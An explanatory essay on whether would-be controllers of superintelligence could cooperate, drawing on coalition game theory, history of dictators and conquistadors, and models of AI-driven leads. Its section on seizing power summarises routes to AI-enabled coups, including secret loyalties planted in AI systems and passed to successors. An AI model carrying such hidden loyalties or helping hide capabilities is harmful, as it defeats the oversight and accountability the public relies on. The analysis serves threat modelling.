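In *Failure at the top* (2016), John Angus Hildreth and Cameron Anderson report a study of how executives from a real organisation worked together in groups. Each group had to choose which of several fictional candidates to recommend to their CEO for a job, according to Quartz's *Powerful people are terrible at making decisions together*. Entrepreneur reports that groups of the most powerful executives agreed less than half the time, while groups of the least powerful agreed 86% of the time. Video recordings showed that the powerful groups argued more about status, shared less information and paid less attention to the task.

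To check whether the executives were domineering to begin with, Hildreth and Anderson gave power to randomly chosen students in one task and then had them negotiate in groups. These students also reached agreement less often than other students. In a similar experiment on creativity, groups of students given power did worse too, even though power tends to help people with tasks they do alone, as the World Economic Forum's *Why it's hard for leaders to work together* (2016) notes.

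Because the students were assigned at random, their personalities can't explain the difference, and a little experience of being in charge was enough to produce it. This supports the pessimists, since heads of government and of companies might fail to agree even if none of them wanted total control. It also weakens the optimists' case, because powerful people would have to lead the alliance against a control-seeker.

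Small laboratory groups resemble a contest for control of the world in that they contain ambition, insecure rank and talented rivals. But their members are often strangers, the session is short, and an experimenter enforces the rules. A group that fails to choose an imaginary manager loses nothing, while leaders who fail to agree about superintelligence could lose their countries or their lives. High stakes give people more reason to compromise but also more to gain by cheating, and no experiment shows which effect is stronger.

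### Dictators and their inner circles

Dictatorships provide evidence with real stakes. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War fell to insiders, such as their own ministers and officers. Popular uprisings removed far fewer.

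Svolik explains this with a model. A dictator needs allies to govern, and the allies want their share of power. The dictator is tempted to take some of that share, and the allies can threaten a coup in response. But they can't see everything the dictator does, and a failed coup could get them killed, so they sometimes let small grabs pass. Each successful grab makes the next coup harder. A dictator who survives long enough becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom the allies can no longer credibly threaten. Consistent with the model, dictators were less likely to fall to a coup the longer they had been in office.

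Stalin rose to power by allying with rivals and later turning on them. In the 1920s he joined Zinoviev and Kamenev to shut out Trotsky. He next joined Bukharin to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. He had all four killed by 1940.

So ambitious people can share power for years while each side can punish the other, as A and B could if they were able to inspect each other's forces. When one side becomes too strong to punish, the sharing ends. The same has happened between states. Hitler and Stalin divided eastern Europe between them in August 1939, and the Soviet Union supplied Germany with grain and oil until Germany invaded it 22 months later. The alliance that then defeated Hitler included Stalin, so a coalition against one control-seeker can depend on another.

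Svolik's cases exclude everyone who wanted to be a dictator but never became one. Those who cooperated worst may have failed early, which would support the optimists' view. But a coalition would have to face people like those who succeeded, and they had gathered enough allies to take over a country.

### Recognising a control-seeker in time

People sometimes unite against a bully. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* describes how tribes have kept leaders in check with ridicule, disobedience, desertion and assassination. Maner and Case say that such methods kept hunter-gatherer groups fairly equal, and that people could again gain high rank through domination only after farming let them accumulate resources on a large scale.

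These defences weaken when groups compete, because a domineering leader can then be useful to the group. Citizens of two rival powers might each tolerate a control-seeking leader because they fear the other side's. Pessimists could reasonably expect a race for superintelligence to produce this situation.

The defences also depend on knowing whom to resist. People who want power often care a lot about their reputation, which gives them a reason to look generous. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* found that arousing the desire for power could make people give more money away, though the effect depended on social presence. In its review of research on psychopathy at work, *Examining the mechanisms linking Dark Triad traits to OCB through LMX* describes people who bully others while charming their superiors.

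A control-seeker with enough self-command could therefore behave exactly like a good coalition member until they betrayed the others. The other members would learn little from past cooperation, because control-seekers and good members would have the same record. In fiction, the heroes recognise the villain early, which makes their alliance much easier to organise.

### The conquistadors and their allies

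People who seek control can fight among themselves and still win, as the Spanish did in Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, defying the governor of Cuba. The next year the governor sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him. Cortés left part of his army in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, marched to the coast, defeated the newcomers and recruited most of the survivors.

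The quarrels were worse in Peru, where Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro began as partners and then fought over the city of Cuzco. Pizarro's side executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in 1541, but Spain still kept Peru.

The conquerors won largely because they found local allies. Tlaxcala, a state long at war with the Aztecs, first fought Cortés and then joined him. After driving the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, the Aztecs sent envoys to Tlaxcala to propose an alliance against them. Some Tlaxcalans favoured the idea, but their leaders refused. When Cortés besieged the capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, by some estimates many more.

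The Tlaxcalans had reason to side with the Spanish, because they knew the Aztecs as enemies and had far less evidence about what Spanish rule would be like. Their choice gained them some privileges, but it also helped put all of Mexico under a foreign power. An alliance of everyone else against the Spanish would have had the numbers to win, but it didn't form because the groups feared one another more than they feared the Spanish.

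Several things helped the Spaniards that may have no equivalent in a contest over AI. They had steel weapons and horses, and smallpox killed huge numbers of their opponents, including an Aztec emperor. The two sides had also never met before, whereas today's powers watch one another constantly. The conquistadors' feuds did less damage because they had a king who could reward winners and punish rebels, but rivals for control of the world would have no one in that role. On the other hand, superintelligence could give its first owner a larger technical lead than Cortés had.

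### Who gets close to control of AI

The pessimists' conclusion depends on the contenders being unusually keen on power. They might be, either because power-seekers are better at reaching the top or because being at the top makes people keener on power.

The best evidence on nasty people suggests that they have no special advantage. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, followed up two groups of former students, 457 in one study and 214 in the other, about 14 years after they had taken a personality test. The researchers measured each person's influence and rank at work, and in the second study they also asked co-workers.

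Disagreeableness had almost no relationship with power. Its standardised effects, which can be read roughly like correlations, were 0.045 and 0.020, neither distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.25 and 0.24 for extraversion. The second study suggests that two opposing effects roughly cancelled out. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous, which was associated with having less.

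So disagreeable people reached powerful positions about as often as agreeable ones did. This suggests that organisations don't weed them out, but it doesn't support the idea that nearly everyone at the top is ruthless. The participants were Americans from selective universities with an average age of about 38, and probably few had as much power as a head of government. Anderson and colleagues measured how people gain power, and they leave open whether disagreeable people are better at keeping it.

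Being disagreeable is also different from wanting control. *Cheating at the Top* classes dominance as one part of extraversion, the trait that did predict power, and reports that dominance explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. Anderson and colleagues' results don't show whether the domineering part of extraversion or the sociable part helped people rise. In an experiment described by Maner and Case, groups of strangers had to agree on the solution to a problem, and both domineering members and members whom the others respected influenced the result.

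A trait that gives people even a modest advantage in gaining power has a larger effect on who reaches the very top. Suppose that wanting power helps people gain it as much as extraversion did, with a correlation of 0.25, and that power and the desire for it both follow a bell curve. Someone with more power than all but one person in a million would then, on average, want power more than almost nine in ten people do. Disagreeableness had a correlation of 0.045 in the first study, so the same person would, on average, be more disagreeable than only about 58% of people.

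On these assumptions, the people at the top would want power more than nine in ten people do, but that is far from valuing only total control. Many may want high office for the autonomy it brings, as Lammers and colleagues found. But a small group of contenders could easily include one or two people who do value only total control, and one may be enough to make the others afraid to disarm.

Direct evidence about the people who run AI projects is mostly anecdotal. In 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that he had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him, although he had said he didn't want to control the final AI. They also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Sam Altman. The emails, which became public years later through a lawsuit, record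 what people suspected of one another during a dispute, so they are weak evidence of anyone's real motives. But the suspicion had consequences. The founders couldn't agree on terms, Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI.

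## Which coalitions hold together

Who shares power with whom depends not only on motives but also on which groups are strong enough to impose a new division on everyone else, and whether every member of such a group would gain by doing so. Game theorists study this with small models of parliaments, juntas and thieves, the simplest of which has three players.

### Three players who always want more

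Suppose three parties, A, B and C, divide one unit of resources, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. If they start with a third each, A and B both do better by taking half each and leaving C with nothing. C can then offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4, which both prefer to what they had. That leaves A with nothing, so A offers C an even split that leaves B with nothing, and the bargaining never settles.

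The core is the set of stable divisions, those for which no group can enforce an alternative that all its members strictly prefer. When all three players are insatiable, the core is empty. For A and B to have no reason to break away, their shares must add up to at least 1, and the same is true of A and C and of B and C. Adding the three conditions counts every share twice, so twice the total would have to be at least 3. This is impossible because the total is 1.

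Voting rules can change the outcome. In games where a group either wins or loses, the core is non-empty only if at least one player is indispensable, meaning that no group can win without them. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper about agreements between countries, restates this classical result and adds that the indispensable players then get everything. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of four parties dividing $100 million. If a proposal needs 80% of the votes, every winning group must include parties A and B, and the core consists of every split of the money between those two. If every party has to agree, all four are indispensable and any division of the full sum is stable. Under such rules, an insatiable party's share is safe only if the others can't win without that party.

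Excluding a player can also reduce the total available. Suppose two players who shut out the third have only v to divide, because they have to fight or because they lose what the third would have produced. The three conditions now require 2 to be at least 3v, so equal division is in the core if v is two thirds or less. Even insatiable players can share stably if excluding one of them destroys at least a third of the total. Today, much of the loss from excluding people is the loss of their work, so parties whose AI systems did all the work would lose much less.

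### The smallest coalition that wins

The political scientist William Riker predicted in 1962 that winning coalitions would be as small as possible, which he called the size principle. Damiani (2026) reconstructs his argument in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*. The argument has four conditions: whatever one side gains the other loses, players can pay one another to join, they are rational, and they have perfect information. Under these conditions, a winning coalition can gain only what the losers lose, so a coalition of everyone gains nothing. Each member beyond the number needed to win is one more person to reward and one fewer to take from, so the others do better by expelling the surplus members.

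Riker's evidence came from history. After the War of 1812, the Democratic-Republican Party had almost no opposition and soon broke into factions. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, nearly everybody claimed to support him, and Riker interpreted Jackson's quarrels in office as an effort to shed supporters he didn't need.

A coalition that shared the resources of space would have value because it could become rich without taking anything from anyone. This weakens Riker's argument, but the three-player game shows another reason to exclude people. A, B and C had no outsider to take from either, yet two of them still gained by dropping the third because they then had fewer people to share with.

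Political scientists soon asked whether members facing expulsion would accept it. Robert Butterworth imagined a five-player game in which a coalition of three wins 30 from the other two players and a coalition of four wins 20 from the fifth. Three members get 10 each, while four get only 5 each, so three of the four want to expel the fourth. The expelled member would go from gaining 5 to losing 15, but could instead pay each of the other three 6 to stay. Those three would then get 11 each, and the payer would lose 13. Riker replied that three players can't end up with 33 between them when the rules set the value of a three-player coalition at 30.

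Mathematical work has only partly supported Riker's principle. Hardin argues in *Hollow Victory* that it is valid only for a very restricted class of games. Shepsle found more support for it in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1974), using one theory of stability, but suspected that the forces that shrink coalitions to the minimum size don't keep them there. According to Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith then proved that in win-or-lose games a stable winning coalition is either minimal or includes members who would do just as well outside it. So a large coalition can still share its gains among only a few members.

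Later models describe the bargaining step by step. In the best-known one, by David Baron and John Ferejohn (1989), a randomly chosen member of a legislature proposes a division and the others vote on it. If nobody can amend the proposal, the benefits go to a bare majority. With three equally placed members who don't mind waiting, the proposer buys one vote with a third of the total, keeps two thirds and gives the last member nothing. Everyone gets a share only if the legislature is small, allows amendments and has very impatient members.

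### Adding players who have enough

All of these results assume that players want as much as they can get. The picture changes if some have satiable preferences, as a few illustrative calculations with the same three players show. (These are not published results.)

If each of the three players is content with a third or less, equal division is in the core. Any two players could impose a different division, but neither would gain from it.

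Now suppose A and B are each content with 0.2 and C is insatiable. The division (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) is in the core, because C needs a partner to change it and neither A nor B has anything to gain. For the same reason, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) are also in the core. C's greed gives C no bargaining power here, and C gets 0.6 only if A and B don't mind giving up the shares they don't need.

If B is insatiable too, the core is empty again. Whenever A has anything, B and C can gain by taking it and splitting it between them. If A has nothing, B or C has at most half. A can offer that player 0.8, keep 0.2 and leave the other with nothing.

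The same reasoning works for larger groups. A division that gives every satiable player enough is in the core as long as the insatiable players can't win by themselves. In a majority vote among 101 people, up to 50 could be insatiable without making that division unstable. The surveys of how much money people want suggest that insatiable people are a minority of the public. But if the contest is among five equally strong governments, three insatiable leaders are enough to make sharing unstable.

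These results depend on the word "strictly" in the definition of the core. When C proposes to cut out B and take B's 0.2, A neither gains nor loses. Under the definition, A counts as unwilling to help, but A might go along with C in return for a trivial favour. A has a firm reason to refuse only if A cares about B or fears being cut out next.

Suppose A and B are only nearly satiable, so that each unit above 0.2 is worth 1% as much to them as each unit below it. Every player now gains a little from having more, so the core is empty. C can offer A almost 0.4 for help against B. But the extra 0.2 is worth only about 0.002 to A, and A would be left alone with C. If there is more than about a 1% chance that C will then take everything, A is better off refusing. An insatiable A would accept the same offer unless the chance of betrayal were more than 50%. So a coalition of nearly contented people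 can hold together even though the core is empty, because each of them has so little to gain from taking a risk.

### Coalitions that survive their own purges

The core depends only on whether a group would gain by breaking away now, so it leaves out players' foresight about who will turn on them next. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study players with this foresight in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

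Each player in their model has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the remaining players' total power can eliminate the rest for good. Each player wants above all to survive. The survivors divide the resources in proportion to their power, so each player also wants partners with as little power as possible. No player can make a binding promise to spare another. A coalition lasts only if no group inside it is both strong enough to purge the others and safe from further purges itself.

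Solving the model starts with the smallest groups. A single player has nobody to fear. A pair of unequal players never lasts, because the stronger one has more than half of their combined power and will eliminate the weaker. The weaker player should therefore refuse to join such a pair.

Suppose players A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Winning takes more than 6 of the total 12, so nobody can win alone. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. A therefore refuses to join B or C against the other, and B refuses to join C against A. All three survive, with 25%, 33% and 42% of the resources respectively.

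Now add Ten, a player with a power of 10. The total is 22, so winning takes more than 11, and Ten needs help. But Ten is stronger than any two of the others combined, so Ten could then eliminate anyone who had helped. Three, Four and Five have 12 between them and already know that they are safe from one another, so they eliminate Ten.

With powers of 3, 4 and 8, there is no coalition at all. Eight has more than the other two combined and rules alone.

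| Powers | Power needed to win | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | More than 6 | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | More than 11 | The players with 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 8 | More than 7.5 | The player with 8 |

Ten is in danger because it is the strongest player but weaker than the other three combined, so it would be safer with either less power or more. If Ten could permanently cut its power to 4.5, Three and Four would prefer it to Five as a partner, and those three would eliminate Five instead. If Ten's power rose above 12, it would rule alone. A leader in a race for superintelligence that understood this would have a reason to hide its progress until it was stronger than all its rivals combined.

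A larger coalition is not always safer. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when members are nearly equal in power, a ruling coalition can have only 1, 3, 7, 15 members, and so on. Groups of four, five or six fail because they contain three members who have a majority and are safe from one another. In a group of six, the three strongest members have slightly more than half of the power. A group of seven holds together because three members are too few to win, and any larger group within it that could win would soon purge some of its own members. By the same logic, a coalition of 190 nearly equal states would shrink to 127.

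Real alliances are unlikely to have exactly these sizes, but the pattern shows that a coalition's members are protected when any group that could purge them would itself be unstable. If two of three rivals come to trust each other completely, the third loses that protection.

The pattern also depends on how much power a purge takes. If it takes more than two thirds of the total instead of more than half, the possible sizes become 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. If nobody can be purged without their consent, any size is possible. Weapons that favour defenders would therefore make more kinds of coalition possible.

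The purges in this model happen because survivors want their victims' shares. Suppose Three, Four, Five and Ten each wanted only an eighth of the resources. All four get more than that if they stay together, so none would gain from a purge. A purge could still begin out of fear if the other three doubted that Ten wanted only an eighth.

The model also assumes that players who have lost cannot return. In their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) list mass protests and revolutions among the threats to a regime, alongside palace coups and the breakdown of its own coalition. A ruling group might keep members it could otherwise purge, because it needs their help against the public. It would need them less if it had an obedient AI army and police force.

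### When wealth is power

The players in Acemoglu and colleagues' model keep the same power however much they own. Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) instead models a game in which any group can rob a less powerful group with certainty and without losses. In one version, a group's power is its total wealth, so each robbery makes the robbers more powerful.

Suppose C owns half of everything and A and B own a quarter each. C is stronger than B alone and could rob B while A stood aside. But C would then own three quarters, and A would be next. If A anticipates this and defends B, together they exactly match C, and the division holds. If C owned 51%, A and B could not stop C even together.

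The balance of power in pillage games is delicate. Jordan found that any stable set, meaning a set of divisions that together represent a balance of power, contains only finitely many divisions. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, found that with three players the core contains at most six divisions. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), Jordan added production and found that the balance of power was usually too delicate to support every efficient division, although a looser notion of stability could support them all.

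In a pillage game, a robbery succeeds if the people who gain are more powerful than the people who lose, as *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (2010) explains. Anyone who neither gains nor loses doesn't affect the outcome. The core treats a contented, indifferent player as someone who won't help the attacker, but in a pillage game that player won't help the victim either.

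Suppose that A, B and C each own a third of all wealth, that A and B are content with 0.2 each, and that power is proportional to wealth. C takes everything A and B have above 0.2, and they don't resist because they are content with what remains. C now has 0.6 against their combined 0.4 and can take the rest. A and B can prevent this only by defending wealth they have no use for. The same preferences made sharing stable under majority rule, but here they lead to a single winner in two steps.

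A broad coalition is safer if its members' power doesn't depend on their wealth, for example if they have a vote or a veto that the richest member can't override. But equal power doesn't guarantee broad sharing among insatiable players. In *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015), a robbery needs the support of only a majority of the people it affects. With three players, the stable set that treats them all alike is the same as in the classic majority game, where two players take half each and the third gets nothing.

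### Dividing and conquering a movement

A coalition may also have to defend itself against an opponent who is already strong. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between a movement that wants AI to assist people and one that wants AI to replace them. The paper focuses mainly on people losing their jobs and the bargaining power those jobs give them, but its mathematics applies to any alliance against a common threat.

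The movement consists of m equal parts and its opponent of n equal parts. The opponent's total strength is s times the movement's. The two sides fight a series of battles, one part against one part, and the odds in each battle depend on how strong the two parts are. The movement wins the conflict once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and the opponent wins once it is m battles ahead. The movement's chance of winning is

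q = [1 − (sm/n)^m] / [1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)],

or m/(m + n) when sm equals n. For an opponent in ten parts, the formula gives these chances:

| Parts in the movement | Opponent equally strong | Opponent twice as strong | Opponent four times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 39% |
| 3 | 97% | 79% | 8% |
| 4 | 97% | 62% | 1% |

A few divisions within a coalition help it slightly against a weak opponent, because the opponent has to get further ahead to win. Against a strong opponent, they are disastrous because each part is too weak to win its battles. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best if the opponent is strong enough.

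In this model, a movement's chance of winning depends as much on whether the control-seekers unite as on whether the movement does. If control-seekers four times as strong as a united movement also unite, the movement's chance drops from 60% to 20%. Poor cooperation among control-seekers could therefore triple the chance of stopping them, but it wouldn't guarantee their defeat.

Park and Tegmark then ask whether members would agree to unite. Let V be the present value to a member of winning the conflict, and c the member's loss from joining a more united movement. The member agrees if V times the increase in q, the chance of winning, is greater than c. For a movement in two parts facing an opponent four times as strong, uniting raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points, so a member would give up as much as about a fifth of V to unite.

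Members may refuse for any of five reasons:

- Myopic members care too little about the future.
- Naive members underestimate how much they would lose if the opponent won.
- Collaborationist members expect to benefit from the opponent's victory.
- Defeatist members think that the opponent will win whatever they do.
- Complacent members think that the opponent is weak.

Underestimating the opponent can be especially harmful. A member who thinks the opponent is only as strong as the movement will calculate that uniting two parts reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 90%, and will refuse even if uniting requires no sacrifice. If the opponent is actually four times as strong, refusing reduces the chance of winning from 60% to 39%.

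A contented member can refuse without making any mistake, since someone who would be equally comfortable whoever won has a V of zero.

In one respect, the model makes unity easier than it is in a real alliance, where a member might hope that the others would do the fighting. Any member in the model can veto a united movement, so nobody can benefit from one without contributing. Park and Tegmark support their model with military examples such as Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97, in which 38,000 French troops separated and defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians. These examples show that division can lead to defeat, but they don't establish how often it decides a war, because they include no alliances that stayed divided and won.

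### Secrecy, speed, errors and growth

Most of these models assume that all players know each other's strength, have time to respond, make no mistakes and can gain power only by taking it from others. A contest over superintelligence might meet none of these conditions.

Secrecy can destroy a coalition that looks safe. If Five has secretly built up a power of 8, Three and Four will believe that the three of them are in balance until Five eliminates them both. Outsiders may find it harder to judge what an AI system can do than to count tanks. But uncertainty can also make coalitions broader. Riker imagined two blocs, each with 48 loyal voters, competing for five independents in a vote that takes 51 to win. A bloc needs only three of the independents, but if it can't tell who will really join, it has reason to make offers to four or five, so the winning coalition may include people it didn't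 need. Rivals who are unsure of one another's strength might similarly want more allies than they expect to need.

Speed matters because a coalition takes time to form. Three, Four and Five can eliminate Ten only while Ten's power is below 12. If Ten's power doubles every year and theirs stays the same, they have about three months. Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists, many of whom decided in 2022 to wait and see whether AI image generators were a real threat. Within a year the generators had improved so much that many of the artists were losing their incomes, and with them much of their leverage.

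The purge model also assumes that players reason correctly every time. Four is safe only as long as Three and Four both see that an alliance with Five would be fatal. One player who wrongly thinks they can handle Five is enough to end the balance. Zinoviev and Kamenev made a similar mistake when they helped Stalin against Trotsky. If the chance of such a mistake is 1% a year, the coalition has a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. For the coalition to last as long as people use the resources of space, the yearly chance of a mistake would have to keep falling.

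Growth makes contented parties easier to satisfy, but uneven growth is dangerous even when everybody is getting richer. Suppose Five's power doubles every year while Three's and Four's grows by 50%. After about 14 months, Five is stronger than the other two combined. Three and Four can foresee this, and today they are still strong enough to eliminate Five together. But Four would then eliminate Three, and can't make a binding promise not to. Three would rather have 14 more months than none, so it refuses to act, and Five wins.

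## Whether one actor could win against everyone else

The coalition models take each player's power as given. Real rulers get most of their power from soldiers, officials and the workers whose output they tax, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate.

In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's water, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day.

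### Seizing power with few people

AI that could fight, administer and produce would remove these checks. It would also let plotters confide in fewer people. If each person involved has a 2% chance of giving the plot away, it stays secret about 13% of the time with 100 people and about 90% of the time with five.

In their paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a small group strong enough to seize power:

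- A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him or her.
- Someone with access to the development process could give AI systems a secret loyalty. If those systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and weapons design, with the equivalent of a huge expert staff that nobody else has.

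The group could then take over the armed forces, build a force of its own, or dismantle the limits on an elected leader's power from inside the government. These routes can overlap. For instance, a leader who had weakened the courts and the legislature would find it easier to put AI loyal to them into the army.

Poor cooperation would matter much less to an actor whose AI could do the work of allies. Insiders removed most of the dictators in Svolik's data who lost power unconstitutionally, but a ruler whose AI does the insiders' work has far less to fear from them. Cortés needed tens of thousands of local allies to take Tenochtitlan, while a modern conqueror with enough machines might need none. The hopeful argument that control-seekers will lose because they lack allies therefore applies mainly to the period before AI can replace those allies.

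That period could be long, because even a group with excellent AI depends at first on people who run power stations, chip factories and data centres. Developers could also build AI systems that preserve the check human refusal has provided. An AI army that wouldn't obey an illegal order would obstruct a usurper as Kapp's civil servants did. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers build AI systems that refuse to help with coups and that outsiders inspect the systems for secret loyalties.

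Someone who took over one country would still have to beat all the others, which would have AI that the new ruler didn't control. Whether the ruler could defeat them would depend on how large the country's lead was and whether it was growing.

### When a lead grows and when it fades

A lead in technology usually fades because copying is easier than inventing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when AI might be an exception. Its model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it.

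Suppose that hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both measured as logarithms. The gaps then change at these rates:

rate of change of x = a·x + β·z

rate of change of z = ρ·x + b·z

Copying usually makes a and b negative, so each gap would shrink on its own. But developers learn how to improve their AI when it is widely used (β), and better AI gets used more widely (ρ). When a and b are both negative, the lead fades if a × b is greater than β × ρ and grows if it is smaller. For example, if a and b are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The follower then catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, which gives a product of 0.01, but the leader pulls away if they are both 0.3, which gives 0.09.

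AI that improves itself could widen a gap in quality between a leader and a follower, even without help from wider use. The follower then can't catch up unless something else changes. A lead can also grow without self-improving AI if the leader spends its extra income on hardware and uses the hardware to earn still more.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of these extreme cases involved a self-reinforcing quality gap. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of extreme cases from 46% to 62%, but it hardly changed how often the follower caught up. In this model, the size of the early lead affects how far ahead the leader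 gets, but whether the follower can catch up depends on whether the quality gap reinforces itself.

These shares reflect the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The value of a could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5 with equal probability, so more than 60% of the runs had a self-widening gap by assumption. The model also assumes that the AI works reliably, and it has only two players, so no alliance can form against the leader. A leader 100 times as rich as its rival would have the means to dominate it, but might not try or might fail.

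The simulations give followers a reason to act early. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich, then tries to cut off the leader's access to advanced computing and slow its expansion. Where the gap was self-reinforcing, even a strong effort prevented the hundredfold gap only about 12% of the time. In the other extreme cases, it worked about 93% of the time.

### Chips, factories and trade

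With more than two players, a leader has to outgrow the combined economy of the rivals that trade with one another. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a growth curve on which larger economies grow faster. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output, another starts with 40%, and the two share no goods or technology. On this curve, when the larger bloc's output has grown a hundredfold, the smaller bloc's has not quite tripled, and the larger bloc produces 98% of the total.

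By the same calculation, if a country starts with less than half of world output, everyone else would outgrow it if they traded freely and had the same AI. The United States has about a quarter. But AI could change the starting shares. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

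Giving up trade would be expensive for a leading country, because no country can make advanced chips entirely by itself and it would have to recreate the missing steps. Forethought replies that a country whose economy was about to double every year, or even every few weeks, might accept a short slump in return for permanent dominance. The country could also threaten to stop trading in order to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

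A stronger objection is that the leader's technology would spread to other countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads in AI. American AI firms, for example, would compete to sell advice to a German robot manufacturer, which would then build better robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Companies that profit from selling abroad would resist that effort. A small group that had already seized the government might be able to override them, so a coup at home would make dominance abroad more likely.

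Secrecy might also become easier with time. If AI systems did nearly all the research inside a few closed data centres, fewer people would know anything worth leaking. But those data centres would be hard to hide. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as things a country can use to speed itself up or slow a rival down, and notes that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

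### How far apart the leaders are in late 2026

Judging by publicly available models, no developer or country has anything close to a decisive lead today. The United States has three companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), while Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns leading China's field.

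Estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China depend on the measure. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting good news about China. It is also hard to infer from test scores how much more powerful one country is than the other.

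Time is a more useful unit. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so their delay behind closed models gives a rough idea of China's delay behind the United States. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average delay of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a delay of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate how good open models are. The delay may soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months because of limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

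All these figures leave out anything developers have not made public. The true gap could be wider if the leaders' unreleased systems are much better than their public ones, though a follower might have unreleased systems too.

Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how quickly AI improves. If capability doubles every T months and a rival is L months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(L/T) times the rival's.

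| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lead | Leader's advantage with a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 512 times |

People who expect one dominant actor have something like the bottom row in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a fast enough intelligence explosion, because the leader could have AI far beyond human level while its rivals' AI was still roughly human-level.

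The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in January 2026 that he thinks the upper rows are more likely. To win against everyone else, a self-improving system would have to go through many rounds of improvement before its rivals start. Training each successor currently takes three to six months, so a four-month lead might allow one round. Faster thinking wouldn't remove the need for more chips and electricity, which take months or years to add. Returns also seem to diminish, since each equal improvement in a model's predictions has required multiplying the resources used to train it. If that continues, the leader slows down and the others narrow the gap.

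Millidge holds this view only weakly and gives a reason to doubt it. A future system might learn new skills as it works, as people do, without anyone training a new model. It could then go through rounds of improvement in days.

Other writers also doubt that a lead would last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points to rapid gains in computing efficiency, which make each capability cheaper to reproduce. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a follower can use the leader's models to catch up. It also argues that if military strength still depends largely on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, a side with cleverer AI but fewer factories might have no decisive advantage.

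### Attack, defence and retaliation

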